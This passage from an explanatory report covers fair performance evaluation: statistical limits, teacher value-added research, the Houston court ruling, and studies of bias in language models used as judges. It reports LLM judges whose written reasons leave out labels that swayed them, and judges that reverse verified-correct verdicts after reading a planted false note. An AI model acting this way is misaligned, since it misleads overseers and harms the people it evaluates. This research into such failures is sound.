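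### What more records cannot settle

Suppose the supervisor gave A only hard cases and B only easy ones, and A resolved 50% while B resolved 85%. The gap of 35 points is the sum of a difference between the workers, *w*, and a difference due to the cases, *d*:

w + d = −35

The workers could be equally good, with the whole gap due to the cases. A could be 10 points better than B but have cases that lower her result by 45 points. She could also be 35 points worse, if the supervisor was wrong to think her cases were hard. With another million cases assigned in the same way, we could measure the 35-point gap more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much of it was due to the workers and how much to the cases.

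The software may report a value for *w* anyway. Many statistical programs break such ties by preferring small values or starting from a prior assumption. Mukundan and colleagues point out that this can select a model that the observations haven't identified as the right one. An evaluator's builder should therefore check whether workers' caseloads overlap before reporting any estimate of a worker's own contribution.

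If another worker, C, also handles only hard cases, the company can still compare A with C. It could also give A and B a few of each other's usual cases, and it would learn more about them that way than from years of additional records under the old arrangement.

### How much one failure should count

Managers often have to react to a single failure, and people and machines alike tend to let a bad outcome colour their view of the decision behind it. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far the failure should change their judgement. Suppose 10% of workers are careless. On an easy case, a careless worker fails 20% of the time and a careful one 5%. After one failure, the probability that the worker is careless is:

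(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.31

The failure triples the probability, but the worker is still more likely to be careful than careless. Now suppose the case was hard, so that careless workers fail 45% of the time and careful ones 40%:

(0.10 × 0.45) / (0.10 × 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.11

Failing the hard case is almost no evidence of carelessness, because careful workers fail such cases nearly as often as careless ones. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the careless workers' failure rate to the careful workers', which is 4 for the easy case and 1.125 for the hard one. About twelve failures on hard cases, with no successes, would shift the judgement as far as one failure on an easy case.

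That count assumes the failures are independent. If a broken database caused five of them, those five are one piece of evidence about the database and very little evidence about the worker.

The company has to justify the numbers it uses. If 30% of workers were careless, the same failure on an easy case would raise the probability that this worker was careless to 63%. A manager who takes the 30% from old ratings may count the same evidence twice, since those ratings may reflect the same unfair caseloads. The company is most likely to lack a figure for how often careful workers fail hard cases. It can estimate this by giving similar cases to several people whose care it has checked separately. An evaluator without any such estimate should not blame the worker.

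### Remedies and their assumptions

Random assignment is the most direct remedy because it breaks the link between the worker and the difficulty of her cases, including difficulty that nobody recorded. For a month, the supervisor could pool the cases that either A or B could handle and assign them at random. This works only if the workers do not swap cases and the supervisor does not override the assignments. Mukundan and colleagues add that random assignment does not guarantee balance in any one trial. With only 20 cases each, A might still get the harder ones by chance. The supervisor would also learn little about how A handles the complaints that only she is trusted with, since those would stay out of the pool.

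A company that can't randomise can compare workers with peers who had similar cases, as in the reweighted figures for A and B. This also removes the effect of events that hit everyone, such as a week when the software was down. The comparison assumes that cases with the same label are equally hard for each worker, apart from chance, and it fails for a worker who has no real peers.

Shrinkage deals with noise. It moves each score towards the average, and moves it further when the score is based on less evidence:

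adjusted score = average + k × (raw score − average)

Here *k* is the share of the variation in raw scores that reflects real differences between people. If *k* is 0.4, a worker 10 points below average gets an adjusted score only 4 points below. Shrinkage reduces the average error across many workers, but it also pulls a new and excellent worker towards the middle. The company must choose which group's average to use, and so assumes that the worker resembles that group. Shrinkage does not correct for a caseload that is unfair every quarter, because the effect on scores looks the same as a real difference between people.

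A negative control, which repeats the analysis on an outcome the worker cannot have affected, can expose an unfair caseload. If the worker appears to "cause" low satisfaction among customers in the week before their complaints reached her, the supervisor is probably giving her unhappier customers. The control must share the suspected confounder with the real outcome and have no other link to the score.

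Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. By the omitted-variable formula, A's lead of 7.5 points would disappear if some unrecorded problem lowered the chance of success by 25 points and was 30 percentage points more common in B's cases, after accounting for the easy and hard labels. Such a problem would have about 30% of the influence of recorded difficulty, which accounted for 25.5 points. Someone who knows the department would have to judge whether that is plausible, but the calculation gives the manager and the worker a specific possibility to argue about.

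When even that is too uncertain, the company can report bounds, the full range of answers consistent with what it is willing to assume. In the example where A had only hard cases, suppose the company assumes that difficulty lowered her result by 0 to 50 points. A could then be anywhere from 35 points worse than B to 15 points better, which is too wide a range to justify a warning.

### Teachers' value-added scores

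American schools provide the best evidence on how these remedies work in practice. Between 2010 and 2015, many states passed laws requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures such as pupils' test scores (Education Week, 2017). Teachers start with different pupils, so many districts used value-added models. These models predict each pupil's score from earlier scores and sometimes from background, then attribute the average difference between actual and predicted scores to the teacher.

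Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, divides that average into four parts:

teacher's average = μ + b + v + e

The teacher's own effect is *μ*. The term *b* is a lasting advantage or disadvantage from the kind of pupils she is regularly given, beyond what the model adjusts for. For example, a teacher with a reputation for handling hyperactive children may get them every year, just as the complaints worker gets the angriest customers. The term *v* is a similar effect that changes from year to year, and *e* is the remaining noise, such as a dog barking on the day of the test. Averaging over several years and shrinking the result reduce *v* and *e*, but do not separate *μ* from *b*.

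In 2010 Rothstein tested for this sorting with a negative control. A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what her pupils learned in fourth grade. But when Rothstein applied standard value-added models to past results, future teachers appeared to have large effects on them. Pupils' progress in fourth grade differed between fifth-grade classrooms almost as much as their progress in fifth grade did. A teacher who receives many pupils who have just had an unusually good year can look ineffective through no fault of her own, because such pupils tend to fall back in the next one.

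Other researchers then questioned the test. *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"* found that the test produced large estimated effects of future teachers even when pupils were randomly assigned to classrooms. Schools may also group pupils by past scores, but most value-added models adjust for those scores, so the grouping does not necessarily bias the estimates. The test could therefore reject a sound model, and it could also pass a biased one.

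Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2016), in *Using Lagged Outcomes to Evaluate Bias in Value-Added Models*, used simulated data to show how unbiased value-added scores can appear biased. In their simulation, whole groups of classes sometimes had a good or bad year together. A good year raised the teachers' estimated scores and also the earlier results of the pupils they would teach next. As a result, the coefficient relating teachers' scores to their pupils' past progress was 0.7, although unbiased scores should seemingly have given zero. When the researchers used the teachers' true effects instead of estimates, the coefficient was zero.

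The simulation shows that a negative control can fail even when a score is unbiased, but it cannot show that real scores are unbiased. As a precaution, anyone building an evaluator can first try the control on simulated data where the right answer is known.

### A test based on teachers changing schools

A better test needs something close to random assignment. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) used records of more than 2.5 million pupils in one large city, later identified as New York, to study what happened when teachers moved. If a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next year's fourth-graders should do worse than the last by about as much as the ratings predict. This assumes that the mix of pupils does not change at the same time, which is plausible because few parents switch a child's school over one teacher.

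The researchers measured forecast bias, which would be 10% if moving pupils to a teacher rated one point higher raised their scores by only 0.9 points on average. Their preferred estimate was 2.6%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 9.1%. The bias rose above 40% when the model left out pupils' earlier test scores. Adjusting only for each pupil's own earlier scores brought it down to about 5%, which removed most of the unfairness in this setting.

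Rothstein repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and got nearly the same results. But he found that when higher-rated teachers arrived, the incoming pupils already had better scores from the year before, so the teachers' moves were not effectively random. After adjusting for this and including classrooms that the original study had left out, he estimated forecast bias at about 15%.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, replied that the link with earlier scores arose mostly because teachers' ratings were estimated from those same scores. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the link in New York fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, and the estimate of forecast bias barely changed. They also argued that Rothstein's method of filling in missing ratings itself created bias. Rothstein's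 answer to the first point was his finding that teacher moves were also related to pupils' family background, which does not come from test scores. Chetty and colleagues found no such relationship in New York.

Despite the remaining disagreement, Chetty and colleagues note that, on every estimate, at least 86% of the difference between teachers' ratings reflects a real effect on pupils. For a district that wants to know how much pupils would gain on average from better-rated teachers, it hardly matters whether the figure is 86% or 96%.

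A rating can be right on average for the teachers who share it and still be wrong about many of them, because some get easier pupils and others harder ones. This matters more to a teacher whose job is at risk. If a teacher's own effect (*μ*) is unrelated to the bias from the pupils she is given (*b*), a forecast bias of 15% means that the variance of *b* is about 18% of the variance of *μ* (1/0.85 − 1). Nobody knows whether the two are unrelated. Rothstein calculates that without this assumption the figure could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. This range is a real example of bounds on a quantity that the test based on teacher moves cannot measure.

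Rothstein considered what this would mean for dismissals if ratings had no noise. With the 18% figure, more than a quarter of the teachers rated in the bottom tenth would not belong there. If schools tend to give more effective teachers pupils who do worse than the model expects, as one study suggests, the share rises to over a third. With a realistic amount of noise and three years of data, it is nearly half. Chetty and colleagues accept that this is the kind of bias that matters for misclassifying individuals, and that their method does not measure it. They think researchers should measure it directly with new experiments rather than derive it from assumptions. Until someone does, neither side's results justify treating an individual teacher's score as a measure of her own contribution.

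### How much of the score is noise

*The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (2009) followed mathematics teachers in five large Florida districts. The correlation between a teacher's scores in one year and the next was 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools (a correlation of 1 would mean that teachers kept the same relative positions). Roughly 30% to 60% of the variation in scores came from noise in pupils' test results. Two-year averages predicted later performance much better than single-year scores.

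The stability of teachers' scores also depends on which pupils they teach. Stacy, Guarino and colleagues found that the correlation between scores from year to year was in some cases twice as high for teachers of some groups of pupils as for teachers of others. A single rule for how many years of data are enough would therefore treat teachers unequally. Stable scores can still be unfair, since a teacher who gets the same kind of difficult class every year will have a score that is consistently too low.

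A negative control shows that noise can look convincingly like a teacher's effect. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) applied common value-added models to the height of pupils in New York City, which no teacher can plausibly affect. The estimated "effects" on height varied between teachers nearly as much as the estimated effects on mathematics and reading. In the working-paper version, the researchers attributed this largely to noise. In the published version, they report that schools did not sort pupils by their earlier height, but say that sorting on something unrecorded remains possible.

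The height study shows that a wide spread of scores is weak evidence that people differ. It does not show that teachers have no effect on learning, and the research on teacher moves is good evidence that they do. A company whose software scores workers anywhere from 31 to 90 out of 100 should check how much spread the software would produce if all the workers were equally good.

### The Houston ruling

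Houston's school district used value-added scores to decide which teachers to dismiss. The private company SAS calculated the scores with secret software. It divided each teacher's score by its standard error and sorted the results into five ratings. Teachers more than two standard errors below the expected level received the lowest rating. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of three school years, between 20% and 25% of those teachers left.

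Dividing by the standard error protects teachers against noise, but not against sorting. More data make the standard error smaller, so a teacher given an unfair class every year would move towards the lowest rating over time. Fixed cut-offs also give different ratings to teachers at −2.01 and −1.99, even though an expert for the teachers testified that the difference between those scores was meaningless.

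The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let one of their claims proceed, that the school district had denied them a fair procedure (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). Teachers had no way to check their own scores, and the district did not check them either. The union's expert could not reproduce the scores even with much more access than a teacher would have. Each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' pupils, so one mistake could alter every teacher's score. The district had told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, partly because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis.

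The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their samples. The controllers had a right to have the samples tested for themselves, and by the same reasoning the teachers needed a way to test their scores. The district could not dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify, though SAS could keep its trade secrets.

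This part of the ruling concerned only whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. The judge considered separately whether the scores measured a teacher's effectiveness, and the teachers lost on that question. Under the Constitution, the district needed only a rational reason for using the scores, and a rough measure was enough. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that there was fairly good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results. A correctly calculated score would therefore have met the standard even if the circumstances of a teacher's pupils had lowered it.

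The court also described an earlier Tennessee case in which the judge misapplied a legal standard to statistics, reasoning that a 68% confidence level must be good enough for a rating because a civil trial needs only 51% certainty. A confidence level is different from the probability that a particular teacher is ineffective, which also depends on the share of teachers who are ineffective, as in the Bayes calculation, and on biases that the confidence level does not account for. With normally distributed noise, about 16% of average teachers would score more than one standard error below average by chance.

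Houston settled the case in October 2017. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the settlement effectively stopped the district from using value-added scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Which signals should affect pay

Employers also use results to set pay, and economists have worked out which information they should use. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström considered an employer who cannot see how hard someone works, but can see a result, *x*, and some other signal, *y*. Pay should depend on *y* whenever it provides information about effort that *x* does not already contain. The employer should ignore *y* only if the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together, given effort *a*, splits into two parts:

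f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the part that involves *x*, so once the employer knows the result, *y* adds nothing about effort.

A worker's pay may therefore need to take account of something she does not control. A did not choose her hard cases, but knowing about them changes what we can infer about her effort from her 58%. By contrast, a bonus based on a coin toss would add risk to her pay without rewarding anything she did. Holmström later applied the same reasoning to peers' results, which are useful for setting one worker's pay only if the same outside events affect them all.

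The theory assumes that the employer knows how likely each result is at each level of effort, but the complaints department lacks this information. The theory is also about incentives, so it does not establish that a worker with a low score deserves blame. But it gives a strong reason to include case difficulty in any pay formula that uses resolved cases.

Companies often ignore this advice when they pay their chief executives. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan estimated how much of each company's performance came from events its executives could not have caused, such as a rise in the world price of oil for an oil company, and then how pay responded to that part. Pay rose about as much for lucky gains as for gains in general. The effect was weaker at companies with a large shareholder on the board, which suggests that closer supervision helped.

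Some payment for luck may be sensible, because a high oil price can make experienced oil executives more valuable to rival firms, and a company may want its managers to respond quickly when prices change. Even so, the boards could easily have checked the oil price and adjusted for it. An AI evaluator trained to imitate such decisions would learn to reward luck.

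## How language models explain people's successes and failures

A company could give the complaints worker's file to a language model and ask why she closes so few cases. The model has learned from text that people wrote, and people make well-known mistakes when they explain each other's results.

Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The patient recovered in one version and died in another, but the physician faced the same risk in both. The students rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. An outcome can be fair evidence if a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, but Baron and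 Hershey gave the students all the relevant information. Outcomes affected the ratings even of students who said, when questioned, that they shouldn't.

The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, and each rated both good and bad outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people, showed different outcomes to different groups, and found the same bias (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). An atlas of replication studies in FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists no other replication.

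People tend to explain behaviour by character more than by circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who knew the writer had not chosen which side to argue took the essay as a sign of the writer's real opinion.

A related theory, actor-observer asymmetry, holds that people blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. The evidence for this theory is weaker. Bertram Malle's 2006 review of 173 studies found almost no such difference on average, although the difference did appear for negative events.

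### Tests of outcome and hindsight bias in models

Few studies have tested language models for outcome bias directly. No known study from 2025 or 2026 gives a current model Baron and Hershey's task, in which the judge rates a person's decision and only the outcome varies between cases.

There is some evidence on hindsight bias in language models, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once it has happened. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and found that the models tended to exaggerate effects seen in people. One experiment concerned hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility, and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, describes its effects as much larger in the models than in people.

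Newer models did better on a different task. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short descriptions of situations with two possible outcomes each. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, it was told that one of the outcomes had happened and estimated what it would have predicted from the situation alone. Jhang ran this test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of effort. When the prompt told the models to set the outcome aside, their estimates for that outcome fell slightly rather than rising.

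Without that instruction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.93 percentage points higher than with it, and Gemini's at high effort were 0.85 points higher. Both differences are below 5 points, which Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. The estimates made without the instruction exceeded the original forecasts by even less, because those made with it were below the forecasts. However, these questions were about how likely an event was, and a model could answer them well and still blame a worker for bad luck.

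The closest test of outcome bias in recent models involves AI agents, many of which write lessons from past runs into a memory that they read before the next one. Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools, one clearly more reliable over hundreds of recorded runs. In the main condition, an agent had chosen the more reliable tool, but the tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record before choosing a tool for the next run.

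Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading a lesson drawn from the chance failure, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Sessions in both groups had the same record and knew about the same failure, so the lesson added no new observations about the tools.

The models varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Opus described the failure as "expected variance". Nakayashiki classed six of the 11 models as carrying the bad luck forward.

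Some of these switches may have been sensible, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. The lesson's effect fell from 18.1 percentage points to 4.2 when the record included a statement that failures were independent, which ruled out this explanation. A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices.

Nakayashiki suggests, without testing the idea, that the instructions for writing lessons could explain why good and bad luck had different effects. After a failure, the instructions told the model to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes that something needed fixing. A company that asks a model "what did this worker do wrong?" makes the same assumption.

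### Effort, ability, difficulty or luck

A model's explanation can also depend on who the subject is. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck*, built about 140,000 prompts from 400 templates covering ten areas of life, such as education, work and sport. A prompt might state that Amina failed her programming class, and offer low effort, low ability, a difficult task or bad luck as the reason. The names stood for men and women of 15 nationalities, six racial groups and six religions. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four answers:

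d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model gives effort 40%, ability 30%, difficulty 20% and luck 10%, *d* is (0.4 + 0.3) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.4. A positive value means the model explains the result mostly by the person's effort and ability, crediting them for a success or blaming them for a failure.

Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest of the three main models, favoured explanations based on difficulty and luck, whereas Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B favoured effort and ability. The choice of model could therefore determine whether a worker is blamed or excused for the same result.

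Explanations also varied with identity. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more explanations based on effort or ability than men from the same groups. The models often attributed failures by Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to the people themselves. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but not all their results fit. French and German people are not obviously marginalised, and White men, like Black men, received mostly external explanations. The study's evidence that identity changes the explanation is stronger than its evidence that the change is always in the same direction.

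All three models favoured effort and ability as explanations more strongly when a prompt described two men failing at the same task than when it described one man failing alone. This result also matters for software that ranks workers. If anything, a second failure suggests that the task is hard, so the models should have favoured effort and ability less strongly.

The prompts in Raj and colleagues' study gave no information about the real cause and did not let the model abstain, so the study measured which explanation a model favors when it has no evidence. An evaluator that can abstain might behave better. The study's measure also combines effort with ability, though a manager would respond differently to a worker who doesn't try than to one who needs training.

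The role a prompt assigns a model can also change how the model explains a failure. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 accounts of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that could come from a slow server or bad settings. Each model read every account twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause each time.

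Models blamed circumstances when they were the actor but blamed the agent when they were the reviewer in 23% to 31% of the 100 cases involving two agents. They did the opposite in 3% to 10%. In the 100 cases involving a human user and an agent, the rate of the first pattern ranged from 5% for GPT-5.1 to 29% for Qwen3-4B.

GPT-5.1 was more consistent in the cases with a human user because it blamed the agent in both roles 94% of the time. Li and colleagues designed the cases to have no right answer, so this consistency doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was accurate. GPT-5.1 also wrote the cases, which may have affected its results.

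### Responsibility, blame and fault

An evaluator judging someone for a bad outcome has to decide whether the person caused it, whether they were responsible for it, and whether they deserve blame. A worker may have caused a loss without being responsible for it, for example because she could not have prevented it. She may also be responsible but not deserve blame, because she had a good reason for what she did.

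Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked about responsibility and blame separately. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, without knowing that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but still chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model rates how responsible each person is and how much blame each deserves, on a scale from "no" to "high".

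The researchers tested 32 models on 7,639 such questions, some based on classic experiments and others on stories from Reddit. Two psychology experts had answered the questions independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the experts agreed. The models did not always agree with the experts, though larger models tended to agree more.

Yu and colleagues also looked for five factors inside the models: whether the person intended the action, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to do so. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect each factor. If *z* is the list of numbers representing that activity just before the model answers, the probe estimates the probability that the factor is present as:

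p = σ(w·z + b)

Here *w* and *b* are values the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probes could detect some of the factors in a type of scenario that was not in their training data.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's activity. They adjusted *w* to remove what it shared with the other factors, then pushed *z* in the resulting direction and checked whether the verdict changed. For comparison, they pushed *z* by the same amount in random directions and in directions from probes trained on scrambled labels. Strengthening a factor should increase responsibility or blame, and the results were consistent with this.

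These findings suggest that a model can consider whether someone could have prevented an outcome when the text makes this clear. They don't show that it can tell from a table of closed cases whether the complaints worker could have done better. The benchmark also treats human judgement as the standard, so a model that copied people perfectly would also copy their outcome bias.

Small changes of wording can matter more to models than to people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, in 19 configurations, stories about two patients who need the same kidney. One has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. The models rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour at an average of 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as the human average of 4.42.

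The models' answers diverged from people's as the questions moved closer to the consequences. Models without extended reasoning held the patient less responsible than people did for the illness and for being denied the kidney. Both kinds of model, with and without extended reasoning, agreed much less than people did that the patient was "at fault" for being denied it. Changing "responsible" to "at fault" did not have a comparable effect on people's answers. When the patient had no access to information about the health risks, the models also reduced the responsibility they assigned more sharply than people did.

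When Hosseini and colleagues asked which patient should get a kidney, most people chose the one without the harmful habit, but the models usually preferred to decide at random. Extended reasoning brought most model families' judgments of responsibility closer to people's, but not their choices about who should get the kidney. Many ethicists would object to punishing patients for their habits, so the models' preference for a random choice is not necessarily a mistake. Even if a model agrees with people about who is responsible, an employer can't infer from this what the model will recommend. A model may also give different ratings from the same file when asked "Is she responsible for the delay?" and "Is she at fault for the delay?"

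A person's own account of what happened can lead a model to blame her more. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote stories of personal conflicts and compared the models' verdicts. Models tended to treat narrators' self-criticism as honest and give them more of the blame, but self-justification also backfired, as it made the models sceptical. Some rewrites also added facts, so the change in blame was sometimes reasonable. But when a worker explains that her cases were hard, the evaluator should check whether they were, whatever her tone.

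Emotion can also affect a verdict. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards anger before asking about cases such as medical errors and drunk driving. Anger tended to make the models assign more blame and recommend more punishment, as it does in people, when extended reasoning was switched on. In some models, the effect weakened, vanished or reversed without extended reasoning. The complaints worker's file is full of angry messages, but nobody has shown that reading such messages affects a model in the same way as steering it towards anger.

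### The same verdict for different motives

A model can reach the same verdict as people but attribute different motives to the person being judged. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two samples of people, one of 125 and one of 742. All of them used a six-point scale to rate the character and motives of a physician who learned of fraudulent billing and either stayed silent or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

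The table uses the story given to the smaller human sample and shows how average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

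People and models both rated a physician's character more highly if the physician reported the fraud. However, people did not think the physician was any keener to help others, and they were more likely to suspect hostility. The models rated the physician as kinder, and three of the five also rated the physician as less hostile. In four of the five models, a hostile motive was also less strongly linked to the character rating than it was among people.

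A company that checked only the character ratings would miss these differences. The motives matter if the evaluator's explanation goes into a personnel file, where a later manager could use it for another decision. The study does not show which account of the physician was correct, because the story did not specify the motives.

### Labels, earlier scores and false warnings

Verdicts can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the work. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of stories, and added labels about who had written each text or when.

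When the first answer was labelled "2025" and the second "1950", GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time, a difference of 30 percentage points. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points. Labelling an answer as an expert's instead of an unknown source's shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Some other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be due to chance with 100 pairs.

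None of the models' written reasons mentioned the labels. They cited qualities such as clarity or completeness, even where a label had changed the choice. A date can be a fair reason to prefer one factual answer over another, but a faithful explanation would then mention it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that models almost never mentioned such labels, and warned that an audit relying on written reasons would miss much of the bias.

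Earlier scores can influence a verdict in a similar way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the text stayed the same, but the prompt described it as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

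Scores fell for seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1 the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points, while Llama-3.3-70B barely changed. In a few cases examined more closely, the presence of a low earlier score mattered more than its exact value.

The researchers then tested the models on industry data that people had already labelled. When shown an earlier verdict, the models failed to make 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made, and changed 10% of their correct judgements to the wrong answer it suggested. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the overall drop in scores.

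A real rating from last quarter may contain some information, unlike these random scores. But if the company shows that rating to the model, the company can't treat the model's new rating as an independent second opinion.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether judges that can check the facts resist such influences. The four judges they tested could run code, query databases and inspect an agent's files. After recording each judge's normal verdict, they added a note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. To reduce the effect of random variation, they took the majority of three verdicts both with and without the note.

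When the note was false, it led a judge to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts it had originally got right. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge opened the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there, and still failed the agent because of the note. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led judges to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

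Brown and colleagues used another model to classify how the judges went wrong. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus's, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In other cases, judges invented supporting evidence or stopped investigating too early. The Claude judges reversed more often on runs where they took more steps to investigate. This may be partly because harder cases could both require more steps and be easier to get wrong.

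On four of the five task sets, a false warning of failure did more damage than a false assurance of success. All the subjects were agents, so the study does not measure how a note such as "her supervisor has concerns" would affect a worker's review. But it does show that other people's opinions can sway an evaluator even when it has access to the evidence.

### What a model's stated reasons can justify

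A company that has to justify the complaints worker's rating may want to give her the model's written explanation. That explanation might correctly mention her slow cases and low customer marks but leave out that the model was also given last quarter's rating, which lowered her score. She could confirm that every sentence was accurate and still not discover the omission.

The model's paragraph can still help if the company checks its claims. If the model writes that colleagues with similar cases closed more of them, the company can look this up in its records. If the records confirm it, they support the rating regardless of why the model made the claim. If the model writes only that the employee "lacks diligence", the company has nothing to check and so no justification for the rating.

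Even if the reason an evaluator gives is true and relevant, it does not show what produced the score. A plausible paragraph that leaves out a label or earlier score that influenced the result would poorly serve as the explanation the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires. To find out whether the label or earlier score mattered, the company has to remove or change it and run the evaluator again.

Reading the model's output is still useful because it reveals some errors. If a judge confirms that all 200 rows arrived and then fails the agent, a reader can see the contradiction. Nakayashiki also found a few answers that named one tool but gave a reason for choosing the other. But a lack of contradictions is weak evidence that a verdict is sound, since the reasons in Marioriyad and colleagues' study also seemed sensible.

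### Findings that rest on older models

Most of these studies tested models that their developers have since replaced. The table lists the older models and any evidence from newer ones on a similar question.

| Study | Models tested | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Almeida and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 | Little hindsight bias in Jhang's forecasts, which did not involve blame |
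| Raj and colleagues | Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B | None known |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None known |
| Wu and Dreher | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-120b | None known |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and five open models | Random numbers had small effects on factual estimates by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Jhang's study |
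| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-4B, QwQ-32B | None known |
| Brown and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B | None known |

The figures from these studies can't serve as error rates for evaluators built on today's models. A company also can't assume that a newer or more capable model is free of the problem. Brown and colleagues found that more capable judges were not consistently harder to mislead, and the effect in the recent models Nakayashiki studied ranged from none to very large. Companies also keep old models in service, sometimes for years, so an applicant screened by GPT-4o today is still subject to that model's biases.

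## Finding which AI agent or step caused a failure

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, an evaluator has to work out from the log which agent went wrong and at which step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team counting the films that appear in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right data. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in tenth place. At step 19, the team answered five, but the correct answer was six.

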